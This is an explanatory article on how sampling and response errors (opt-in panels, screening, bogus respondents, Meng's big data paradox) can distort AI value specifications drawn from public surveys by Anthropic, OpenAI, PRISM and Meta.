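# How sampling errors and poor survey answers distort publicly sourced AI values

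## What is a publicly sourced value specification, and where can survey error enter it?

A value specification is whatever model trainers use to decide how an AI model should behave. It may be a list of written principles, a set of scoring criteria, or a record of which answers people preferred. AI companies have mostly written these specifications themselves. Since 2023, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have also tried surveying the public online and turning the replies into principles, criteria or data.

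One motive for sourcing values from the public is legitimacy. Anthropic's October 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values" and described a survey meant to share that role. But if the survey's participants differ from the public, or did not mean what they typed, a model trained on their answers will carry values that the public never expressed, while its makers describe them as the public's.

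Public input reaches a model in eight steps. The developer chooses a population whose views should count, recruits some of its members, and asks them for rules, ratings or rankings. Staff or software then clean the answers, weight them (count some participants more than others, so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits) and aggregate them into a collective result. Someone writes up the result as a specification, and engineers train a model on it. Real projects skip or merge some of these steps. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on Anthropic's survey, lists design decisions at every stage of that project's process and calls many of them subjective.

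### Principles, criteria and recorded preferences

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public assemblies on AI, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The team turned the most widely agreed statements into a "constitution" of written principles. It then trained one model on this constitution and a second on Anthropic's own list, keeping the rest of the training the same.

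OpenAI's CoVal dataset, released in January 2026, contains scoring criteria for individual prompts. According to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people ranked four candidate replies to each prompt, rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own criteria. For a prompt asking whether universal basic income would help the US economy, the top criteria include citing evidence from real pilot schemes and not implying that poorer people are lazy.

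The PRISM dataset, from a team led at the University of Oxford, records people's preferences between AI answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and score the replies. Several models answered each opening message, so the scores also show which answers each person preferred. The dataset links every score to a profile of the person who gave it.

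Mistakes are easier to notice in a list of principles than in a large set of scores. A reader can spot an odd sentence and object to it, but a careless score among the 68,371 in PRISM looks like any other, and only a statistical check is likely to find it.

### How a specification trains a model

In preference training, people compare answers and engineers adjust the language model so that it produces more answers like the winners. A reward model usually sits in between: a second model, fitted to the comparisons, that gives any new answer a score. Kirk and colleagues note that developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula for this. Under it, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

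P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of one point means about 73%.

Constitutional training replaces many of the human comparisons with a written text. A grader model picks which of two responses to each stored prompt better fits a given principle, and engineers train on those picks. CoVal's criteria can also be used to grade responses, though Hitzig and colleagues used them to compare existing models.

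### What has reached a model in public use

The documented influence of these surveys on models that people use comes to one principle at Anthropic and some edits at OpenAI.

Both models Anthropic trained for its 2023 project were small and experimental. The company used only one principle from the project in its products. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's technical description of the models it announced in March 2024, reports that the company added an instruction to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles came from the list Anthropic had published in May 2023.

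In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its standalone principles with a long explanatory document, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. In announcing the change, it credited feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and mentioned no public survey. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, an Anthropic post from May 2026, describes more recent dialogues with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hoped these dialogues might inform the document, but the participants are not a sample of the public.

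OpenAI uses survey results more directly. *Collective alignment* (2025) compared how about 1,000 people ranked replies with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same replies by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI proposed edits based on the disagreements, then adopted some, deferred others, and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. CoVal's criteria come from the same study, but Hitzig and colleagues call CoVal an experimental dataset.

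Adopting an edit to a specification changes the target for the models' behavior, but the models may still not meet it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment and conceded that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Kirk and colleagues offered PRISM as a resource for other researchers, not as part of a product.

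### What no survey can settle

Even a perfect survey would not settle whether public opinion should decide a model's values. The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitutional process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern the model for everyone. Majorities can be mistaken or unfair to the people they outvote.

Huang and colleagues rely on a different justification, from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, through a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. On that view, a skewed sample is a moral fault as well as a statistical one, because it gives an arbitrary advantage to whichever group answers more surveys.

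OpenAI's reviewers weighed participants' preferences against risks that participants had no reason to consider when judging one prompt at a time, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. Even if the reviewers were right to do this, an accurate measure of what the public prefers is still useful, at least for knowing when the company is overruling the public.

### Where the errors enter

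Survey methodologists classify the errors in an estimate by the stage where they arise, and call the full set total survey error. These classes apply fairly well to the steps between the public and the model, until training begins.

| Step | Class of error | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a population | Coverage | The panel or list leaves out people who belong to the population |
| Recruit | Selection | Those who take part hold different opinions from those who do not |
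| Ask | Measurement | The recorded answer differs from the person's view |
| Clean | Processing | Staff or software delete sincere answers, or keep worthless ones |
| Weight | Adjustment | The chosen traits or population figures fail to correct the imbalance, or make it worse |
| Aggregate | Processing | The scoring rule distorts the pattern of opinion |
| Write the specification | Processing | Rewording changes what participants asked for |
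| Train | Outside the survey classes | The model departs from the specification |

Coverage error concerns people the survey could never have reached, and selection error concerns people it could have reached but did not. The two are easy to separate in a probability sample, which researchers draw at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, so that they know each person's chance of selection. They are harder to separate in an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for pay, because joining the panel is already a form of self-selection. OpenAI required participants in its study to read English and lists that requirement among the sources of "selection bias", but a methodologist would call it coverage error because the survey was meant to inform a product used worldwide.

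Measurement error depends heavily on how the developer asks the questions. Anthropic's participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can submit new ones. In pilots without example statements, many participants were confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise, so the team supplied 21 examples and required each person to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Better instructions help people who are trying to answer. They are less effective against low-effort responses, which real people give without reading or thinking, and against bogus respondents, who lie about who they are or answer insincerely. Some answers come from a language model, and others are non-attitudes, which are replies from people who have no opinion on the question. A dataset's contamination rate is the share of its answers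 that fall into any of these categories.

CoVal has its own measurement problem. Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so each participant-written criterion was rated only by its author. To allow for this, Hitzig and colleagues use a scoring formula that mildly discounts criteria with few raters. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of its number of raters, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average.

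Processing involves more steps here than in an ordinary opinion poll because the raw material is text. Moderators cut the 1,127 statements that Anthropic's participants submitted to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense and abuse, as well as proposals they judged unworkable, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Merging duplicates kept any one idea from dominating the list but discarded evidence of how many people shared it, and Anthropic wrote that it was not sure it had struck the right balance. In CoVal, language-model classifiers did much of this work, removing entries such as "+1" and "I like this", along with criteria they classed as contradictory, unclear or too subjective. A classifier that misreads some participants' phrasing more often than others' would underrepresent those participants' views, and nobody reading the finished dataset would see what was missing.

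Rewording can shift meaning even when the editors are careful. To fit the format of constitutional training, Huang and colleagues changed "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful". The edit is as small as the template allows, but it turns a participant's request for respect into an instruction for the grader model to prefer as much respect as possible. OpenAI's rules were further removed from what participants said, since participants ranked replies and a researcher or a reasoning model had to infer general rules from the rankings. OpenAI did not check with the participants that its final proposals reflected what they meant.

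Adjustment error can occur only when researchers adjust the data, for example by weighting it, and the stages Huang and colleagues describe include no weighting. They instead tried to balance the sample by age, gender, income and geography during recruitment. A sample that matches the population on all four can still differ from it in opinion.

The final step has faults that no survey method addresses. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely their model followed its constitution, so even with a flawless list of principles, they would not have fully known how it would behave.

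### Random error and systematic error

Any of these faults can distort a result in two different ways. One is random error, which has no consistent direction and shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose that 60% of the public agrees that a chatbot should keep its political opinions to itself. A simple random sample of 1,000 people will usually give a result between 57% and 63%, with the variation due to chance alone. With 10,000 people, the margin falls from three points to about one.

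Now suppose the researcher uses an opt-in panel, and people who agree with the statement are one and a half times as likely to be on it as people who disagree. The population has 60 supporters for every 40 opponents, so the panel has 90 for every 40, or 69% support. The nine-point gap between the panel and the population is systematic error, or bias. A sample of 1,000 from this panel gives 69% with a margin of about three points, so the range excludes the true figure of 60%. A sample of 100,000 reduces the margin to 0.3 points but leaves the nine-point bias unchanged.

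The effective sample size expresses this damage as the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate. Measured by root-mean-square error, which combines both kinds of error, the panel of 1,000 is as accurate as a random sample of about 27 people, and the panel of 100,000 is as accurate as one of about 28.

Recruiting a large number of volunteers does little by itself to prevent selection bias. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries. The sample is enormous for this field, so random error in its overall percentages should be tiny. But all the participants already used Claude and accepted an invitation to talk about AI, and the sample's size doesn't show how closely their hopes and fears resemble those of people who did neither.

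Random error still matters somewhat, because fewer people judged each item than the headline sample sizes suggest. Anthropic's roughly 1,000 participants cast 38,252 votes, or at most about 139 on average for each of the 275 statements that survived moderation. If those votes behaved like a simple random sample, a statement with 60% support would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. CoVal had about 17 participants per prompt, and the same calculation gives a margin of more than 20 points.

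Careless answers bias survey results, even when the people giving them click at random. If a tenth of participants choose between "agree" and "disagree" by chance, half of that tenth will agree with any statement, which pulls every result towards 50%. A statement with 60% sincere support comes out at 59%, which hardly matters, but one with 95% comes out at 90.5%. Recruiting more participants of the same kind will not correct this error.

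## Who took part in these projects, and who was left out?

The main projects all relied on people who chose to take part, rather than on a random sample of the target population. Most recruited through a company that supplies survey participants or data workers. Quotas and entry requirements narrowed the group further.

The largest of these projects is Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta. To build it, 3,603 people in five countries compared chatbot replies 233,319 times (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The table compares its recruitment with that of the Anthropic, OpenAI and PRISM projects.

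| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 study | CoVal follow-up | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | PureSpectrum | Unnamed | Unnamed | Prolific | Unnamed data-labelling company |
| Participants | 1,002 | About 1,000 | 982 (685 returning, 297 new) | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Location | US | 19 countries, with about a third of participants in the US | 31 countries for the new participants | 38 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
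| Quotas or matching | Age, gender, income, geography | None described | None described | UK and US: age, ethnicity, gender. Elsewhere: gender where possible | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 |
| Entry requirements | Some familiarity with generative AI | Ability to read English, plus unspecified criteria | None described for the new participants | Adult English speakers | Some English, plus the local language |
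| Weights | None described | None described | None described | Partial correction of the UK and US samples | None described; balanced subsets instead |
| Information on data quality | Moderation rules; anonymised data | Rules for deleting written criteria, but no count of deletions | No checks on participants described | 1,396 of 1,500 went on to the conversations | Attention tests, audits and more than 350 removals |

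### Matching on a few traits

Huang and colleagues describe their participants as a representative sample of US adults. They balanced the sample on four traits but could not include race, because they relied on PureSpectrum's demographic tracking tools. Kirk and colleagues matched their UK and US samples to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. When they compared the results with recent census data, they still found some skew, which they partly corrected. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 survey of 1,000 "demographically representative" Americans, which had OpenAI as its audience. The project's summary doesn't list the traits on which the sample was representative.

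Matching even a few traits can be difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave their supplier targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The supplier could mostly invite the right mix of people, but those who completed the work didn't match it. In India, 69% of participants were men and 74% were aged 18 to 34. Participants over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed live help by video call, and their work often arrived late or incomplete.

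The researchers ran a second recruitment wave aimed at the missing groups, then selected 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity came within ten percentage points of the targets in every country. They could not balance education as closely. Among US participants in this subset, 41% had at least some graduate education, while only 9% had no education beyond secondary school. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

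Balancing the sample's demographics also did little to reduce its political skew. In the full Italian sample, 27% of participants placed themselves on the left and 9% on the right, compared with 24% and 10% in the balanced subset. Some of this gap may reflect the target population, because Meta was trying to match each country's users of generative AI, who may lean further left than other adults. About half of the Italian participants did not place themselves on the scale. Still, a developer who checked only age, gender and ethnicity would not have noticed the imbalance.

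An imbalance in a trait matters more when that trait is strongly linked to opinions about AI. The best evidence of such links comes from a reanalysis of PRISM, whose participants each wrote instructions for an imaginary AI model. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these instructions by the values they expressed. (Hale also worked on PRISM.) After adjusting for other traits, they found that people with a graduate or professional degree were 11 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness and 9 points less likely to ask for kindness and support. Men were 12 points less likely than other participants to ask for kindness and support.

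These differences are noticeable, but an unbalanced sample shifts the overall result by only a fraction of them. If graduates' demand for truthfulness is 11 points higher than other people's, a sample with 30 percentage points too many graduates would raise the overall figure by about three points (0.30 × 11). Imbalances in age, sex and education can each cause an error of this kind, and the errors may add up or partly cancel.

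### Countries and languages

About a third of the participants in OpenAI's 2025 study lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. The others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read the prompts in English.

PRISM tried harder to recruit participants from around the world. Prolific's workers outside the UK and US were concentrated in Europe and North America, so Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies and set quotas to give each region a similar number of people. But they also included large UK and US samples, and they acknowledge that the dataset as a whole skews white, Western and educated. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that it has little coverage of the Global South. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces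 a newer multi-country dataset, also criticises PRISM's heavy skew towards Western countries.

Community Alignment is less dependent on English, since 66% of its comparisons are in other languages. But participants still needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the supplier's auditors checked written explanations in English. The requirement made quality control easier but excluded people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese. Zhang and colleagues think it may also have made people with less education harder to recruit.

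Some evidence suggests that people with different levels of English want different things from AI. In PRISM, native speakers were 10 points more likely than others to object to AI models that are biased or try to influence their users. People with intermediate English were 19 points more likely to ask for careful reasoning, although the margin of error runs from 6 to 32 points. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale adjusted for broad cultural region, but the language gaps may still reflect differences between individual countries. Everyone in PRISM knew enough English to complete the survey, so these comparisons can't show what people who don't know English would have said.

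A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues avoids that problem. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries, matched on age, gender, education, region and, in the US, race. Participants outside India answered in their national language, while half of those in India used Hindi and half used English. Each person chose among four replies to everyday requests, such as requests for travel advice. Three replies expressed different values, and the fourth was the default reply of Llama, Meta's language model.

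Americans chose the default reply 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with the other three countries in between. A sample dominated by Americans would make the default look more popular than it is across the five countries. Translation may explain some of this gap, since the replies were originally in English.

When the researchers set the default reply aside, they found similar preferences in all five countries and wide disagreement within each one. They measured preferences for traditional versus secular values and for security versus self-expression. On these dimensions, at least for everyday requests, the countries a project includes seem to matter less than the people it recruits within them. Zhang and colleagues suspect the countries looked alike because the prompts were not political. The result is therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's study, whose prompts deliberately covered contested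 subjects.

### Screening out people who did not know about AI

Anthropic's project had a narrower entry requirement. Huang and colleagues asked potential participants whether they had read news articles about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, and turned away people who had no familiarity with it. They had run a pilot without this screen and got poor data, despite trying to educate participants about the subject.

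The screen probably improved the answers, because someone who has never heard of generative AI is likely to give answers that reflect no real opinion when a survey asks for rules. But it also meant that the survey could describe only US adults who had already heard of generative AI, rather than all US adults.

Huang and colleagues argued that this would not bias the sample too much, citing a Pew Research Center finding that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. The figure is weak support because it implies that 42% had not heard of ChatGPT, and many of them would presumably have failed the screen. Awareness had probably risen by the time of the survey, so the share who had not heard of it may have been lower, but it was unlikely to be negligible.

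The resulting bias depends on two things, the share of the population that the screen excludes and the difference in opinion between the two groups:

bias = u × (F − U)

Here u is the share of the public that the screen excludes, F is support among the familiar people who pass it, and U is support among those who fail it. If u is 42% and F is 10 points higher than U, the survey will overstate public support for a rule by 4.2 points. If the screen excludes only 20% of the public, the error falls to 2 points.

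For any single statement in Anthropic's project, an error of this size is smaller than the random error of about eight points. The difference in opinion would have to reach 19 points for the two errors to be equal. But the screen, unlike random error, could shift the results for every statement about caution or freedom in the same direction. The demographic quotas only partly protect against this, because a 70-year-old who follows AI news can fill a place meant for 70-year-olds but may not share the views of those who have never heard of AI.

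So the harm depends on whether people who know more about AI want it to behave differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale provide some direct evidence from PRISM, which recorded each participant's familiarity with language models. They found no clear link between familiarity and requests for any of the ten most common values, which include truthfulness, politeness and safety.

They did find a link with attitudes to guardrails, meaning the rules and restrictions that stop a model from giving certain answers. Only 162 people mentioned guardrails. Among them, those very familiar with language models were 23 points less likely than the rest to be clearly in favour. If the people Anthropic's screen admitted and those it excluded differed by that much, excluding 42% of the public would shift measured support for guardrails by almost ten points.

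That 23-point difference is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from 1 point to 44. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also tested more than 20 links between familiarity and particular values, so chance alone could have produced about one result this strong. They present the whole analysis as a way to generate hypotheses.

Their other results are not very reassuring either. They estimated a difference of only one point in requests for kindness and support between people who were somewhat familiar with language models and people who were not familiar at all, but the margin of error runs from −13 to +14. Kirk and colleagues asked only the 84% of people who had used a language model, directly or indirectly, how often they used one. The full list of answers in the reanalysis has no category for "never". Unless the researchers filled in the missing answers, the regressions that use this list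 left out the people who had never used a language model, who are the most likely to fail a familiarity screen.

The existing evidence therefore can't show whether Anthropic's screen did much harm. It gives more reason to worry about rules on refusals and restrictions than about rules on truthfulness or politeness.

PRISM shows that a project can include at least some people who know little about AI. About 10% of its participants said they were not familiar with language models at all. Kirk and colleagues gave everyone a short introduction and then let them talk to the models. This worked better than the explanations in Anthropic's pilot, perhaps because it is easier to judge a reply on the screen than to propose a general rule for a technology one has never seen. But 10% is far below the 42% of Americans who had not heard of ChatGPT earlier that year. Awareness had grown and the questions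 were different, but people who join online panels may also know more about AI than the public does. If so, recruiting from a panel excludes many people unfamiliar with AI before any screening question is asked.

Leaving out non-users would be less of a problem for Community Alignment, because Meta set out to match the people who use generative AI. That population is reasonable for a company that wants to serve its customers, but too narrow to support a claim about what the public wants, since AI models also affect people who do not use them.

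### Who dropped out, and who was removed

Some people also left after recruitment. In PRISM, 104 of the 1,500 people who completed the opening survey never rated a conversation. The Collective Intelligence Project followed its survey of 1,000 Americans with a roundtable where participants could speak to OpenAI directly, and six people attended.

About two-thirds of CoVal's original participants (685 people) returned for its follow-up study. Hitzig and colleagues do not report how many they invited. People who come back for a second study may be more interested in AI or more comfortable with long surveys. The 297 new participants provide a partial check, because they had not seen the earlier prompts or criteria. Both groups preferred the reply that CoVal scored higher a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria reflect more than tastes peculiar to the first group. But the new participants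 had also opted in, so the check can't detect a bias that both groups share.

Zhang and colleagues describe how Meta removed more than 350 people for poor work. In the training phase, about 9% of tasks were attention tests in which only one reply was relevant to the prompt. In one test, the prompt asked for a school science essay, and the replies were an essay, a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise. Meta removed anyone who failed two of these tests. In the main phase, participants explained 28% of their choices in writing, and auditors checked a sample of the explanations. The auditors removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted the same text or appeared to be using AI tools.

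If the final total of 3,603 does not include the people removed, Meta rejected about one participant in eleven. Zhang and colleagues do not break the removals down by age, education or first language. Explanations had to be in English, so auditors may have rated sincere participants with weak English as careless. Without the breakdown, nobody can tell whether the checks made the sample less balanced while improving the answers.

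### What the projects did not publish

OpenAI disclosed the least about its recruitment. In its accounts of the 2025 study and CoVal, it did not name a supplier, state what participants earned, or describe any quotas or attention tests. It did publish summary statistics on participants' age, gender, race, education and use of AI. It also mentioned, but did not specify, entry requirements other than the ability to read English. Hitzig and colleagues reported that about 15,000 criteria remained after cleaning, but not how many they deleted, so outsiders cannot estimate the contamination rate from the deletions.

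Zhang and colleagues reported much more, including where their recruitment failed. But they withheld the supplier's name and didn't report how many people in each group accepted an invitation. Those figures would show whether older people were missing because they declined to take part or because they gave up on the software. A simpler tool would help only if they gave up on the software.

In their account of recruitment for Anthropic's project, Huang and colleagues do not report how many people failed the familiarity screen, which is the most useful missing number. They released the anonymised statements and votes, so other researchers can look for careless voting among the 1,002 participants. But the people who failed the screen cast no votes, so the data cannot show how their opinions differed.

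## How far do opt-in samples miss the public?

A sample can match the public's demographics but not its opinions, so survey researchers test it by asking about things that official records establish, such as how many adults voted or received food stamps. The error is the gap between the survey's percentage and the official one. There are no official records of how blunt people want a chatbot to be, so these benchmark studies are only indirect evidence about values, but they do show how large the errors usually are and which groups they affect most.

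### Checks against official figures

In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, gave the same questionnaire to six online samples of about 5,000 US adults each. Three samples came from commercial opt-in suppliers, and three came from probability panels, which recruit by post from randomly selected home addresses. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) checked all six against 28 benchmarks on subjects such as voting, health and work. The opt-in samples had an average error of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the probability panels. The most accurate opt-in sample had an average error of 5.0 points, which was still higher than the 3.0 points of the least accurate probability panel.

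These errors remained even though the opt-in suppliers filled quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education, and Pew then weighted all six samples in the same way. The weighting variables included religion, political party, voter registration and frequency of internet use, according to a Pew presentation on the study. None of the AI projects describes adjusting for so many traits, so their errors could well be larger.

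Accuracy varied widely by question. About half of the opt-in results were off by more than five points, while a fifth were within two. On average, the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. They were accurate on citizenship, English proficiency and the 2020 presidential vote, though their accuracy on the vote is less impressive because Pew had already weighted the samples by political party.

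The errors also differed between groups, as these averages across 25 of the benchmarks show.

| Group | Average error, opt-in samples (points) | Average error, probability panels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Ages 30–64 | 7.5 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Ages 65 and over | 2.6 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Non-Hispanic White adults | 5.8 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
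| No education beyond high school | 6.8 | 3.6 |

Mercer and Lau attribute much of the opt-in error to bogus respondents, who often claim to be young or Hispanic. That would explain why the opt-in samples were so accurate for people over 65, a group with almost no bogus respondents.

All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, while two of the opt-in samples came within one point. Joining a panel in response to a mailed letter is public-spirited, and the people who do it also vote more. Mercer and Lau put the panels' response rates at between 1.4% and 7%, once everyone who declined to join, left the panel or skipped the survey was counted as a nonrespondent. A probability panel is therefore a better measure of the public than an opt-in sample, but still an imperfect one, particularly on questions about civic duty.

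### Young adults, Hispanic adults and the churchgoing survey

Pew later found similar errors in opinion questions. In December 2023 an opt-in poll made headlines by reporting that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth." Pew repeated the question word for word a month later on its own probability panel. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% of under-30s agreed, the same as in every other age group. The opt-in poll had also found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances. The figure was 23% on Pew's panel and between 26% and 28% in three other probability surveys from 2023.

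In a 2022 opt-in survey, 24% of the participants who said they were Hispanic also said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of the other participants. A developer who used such a sample to learn what Hispanic Americans want from a chatbot would be relying in large part on people who gave false answers.

A British case shows that the problem can also create a false trend. YouGov surveyed adults in England and Wales for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, and found that 12% went to church at least monthly in 2024, up from 8% in 2018. The share of 18- to 34-year-olds who went regularly had apparently more than tripled. The samples were large (19,101 people in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024, according to Baptist News Global), so the margin of error from chance was about half a point.

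Surveys that choose addresses at random found no such revival. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026) cites the British Social Attitudes survey, in which the share of adults who were churchgoing Christians fell from 12% in 2018 to 9% in 2024, and from 8% to 6% among 18- to 34-year-olds. NatCen's *No revival in sight*, which extends that series to 2025, reports that attendance remains below its pre-pandemic level. YouGov's survey covered a slightly different area, but if the random samples are right, its figure for all adults was about four points too low in 2018 and three points too high in 2024.

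The Bible Society withdrew its report in March 2026, after YouGov found fraudulent respondents in the groups the report had emphasised. The survey had set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov said that fraud tends to matter more in hard-to-reach groups, because fewer genuine people are available. The AI projects that set quotas face the same risk. A quota for young people ensures only that a certain number of participants say they are young, and if the supplier runs short of real young people, fraudulent respondents can fill the gap.

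### How a tiny correlation becomes a large error

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gives an exact formula for how the error in a sample depends on who takes part. The formula applies to any sample, random or not, provided that people's recorded answers are true.

Give each member of the population two numbers. R is 1 if the person took part in the survey and 0 if not. G is 1 if the person agrees with a statement and 0 if not. The average of R across the whole population is f, the fraction who took part, and the average of G is the true level of support. The sample's level of support is the average of R × G divided by f, since only participants' answers count. The error is the difference between the two:

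error = average(R × G) / f − average(G) = [average(R × G) − f × average(G)] / f

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which measures how far taking part and agreeing go together. A covariance equals a correlation, ρ, multiplied by the standard deviations of the two variables. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R can only be 0 or 1. Putting this in and dividing by f gives Meng's identity:

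error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which is largest, at 0.5, when the public divides evenly. If everyone agrees, σ is zero and even a badly skewed sample gives the right answer. The middle factor is large when only a small part of the population takes part. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion, which Meng calls the data defect correlation.

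Take a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 260 million adults, roughly the size of the US adult population. The sampled fraction f is 1 in 260,000, so the middle factor is √259,999, or about 510. Suppose the public divides evenly and the correlation is 0.0002:

error = 0.0002 × 510 × 0.5 = 0.051, or about 5 percentage points

In the survey of 1,000 people, 55% express support, but the true figure is 50%. A simple random sample of 96 people would typically be off by the same amount, so by this measure the larger survey is no more accurate.

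A correlation of 0.0002 is not small for a survey like this, because so few people take part that the correlation could not exceed about 0.002 even if every participant agreed with the statement. To produce it, about 4.2 of every million supporters and about 3.5 of every million opponents would have to take part. That difference could easily arise if, for example, supporters spend slightly more time online. Random selection prevents this and typically keeps the correlation near 0.00006 in a population of this size.

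Recruiting more people through the same channel doesn't reduce the error. Supporters remain 1.23 times as likely as opponents to take part, so the sample remains 55% supporters. A larger f makes the middle factor of the identity smaller, which would reduce the error if the correlation stayed at 0.0002, but the correlation rises by just enough to cancel the reduction.

| Participants | Correlation ρ | Measured support | Margin of error from chance | Range a pollster would report | Bias |
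|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 55.1% | ±3.1 points | 52.0–58.2% | 5.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 55.1% | ±1.0 point | 54.1–56.1% | 5.1 points |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 55.1% | ±0.3 points | 54.8–55.4% | 5.1 points |

The largest survey gives the wrong answer that looks most precise. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The American Association for Public Opinion Research has warned that it is misleading to publish a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample, as the pollster Gary Langer noted in a conference talk, *Opt-in Online Research* (2026).

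Researchers can't calculate the correlation from the survey alone, because everyone in the data took part, so they need the true answer from another source, such as an election. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, used the 2024 US presidential result to check a survey of 60,000 adults. The survey's organisers had drawn a target list of people from census data and picked the most similar member of YouGov's panel for each one. Before weighting, the sample's state-level estimates of Donald Trump's vote share were still typically 13 points out, and consistently too low. Limiting the sample to people with a confirmed voting record reduced the typical error only to 12 points.

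In that survey, the estimate from California's 4,035 participants was about as accurate as one from a random sample of 13 people, and Wyoming's 88 participants were equivalent to a random sample of 17. The effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state. Weighting after the election removed most of the error, but the weights used the election result, which no pollster has in advance. The unweighted sample is the nearest parallel to Anthropic's survey, which also relied on balanced recruitment and for which no weights were described. The parallel is imperfect because support for Trump may be unusually strongly linked to avoiding surveys.

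Chooi also showed that pollsters could have reduced the error to 5 points before the election by assuming the same correlation as in 2016. An AI developer can't use that method, because no election measures what the public thinks about chatbots.

### The vaccine surveys

The clearest real example of the paradox comes from surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. In early 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys with the CDC's count.

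The largest survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose by 17 points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. A poll by the news site Axios and the research company Ipsos had only about 1,000 participants per round. It was off by about four points in May, and its margin of error included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

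Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. By Meng's identity, a correlation of roughly 0.01 between taking part and being vaccinated is enough to reduce accuracy this much.

Both of the big surveys invited people at random rather than using an opt-in panel. Facebook drew from its active users, and the Census Bureau drew from households for which it had an email address or mobile number. The bias came from who was on the list and who chose to reply. An opt-in panel has both of these problems and also lacks the random invitation. Axios–Ipsos, by contrast, used a panel that recruits from a near-complete list of addresses and gives tablets and internet access to members without them.

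Education explains some of the Facebook survey's error. Only 21% of its weighted sample had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults, and people with less education were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Household Pulse survey adjusted for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the remaining error was related to political allegiance and rural residence, which neither large survey adjusted for.

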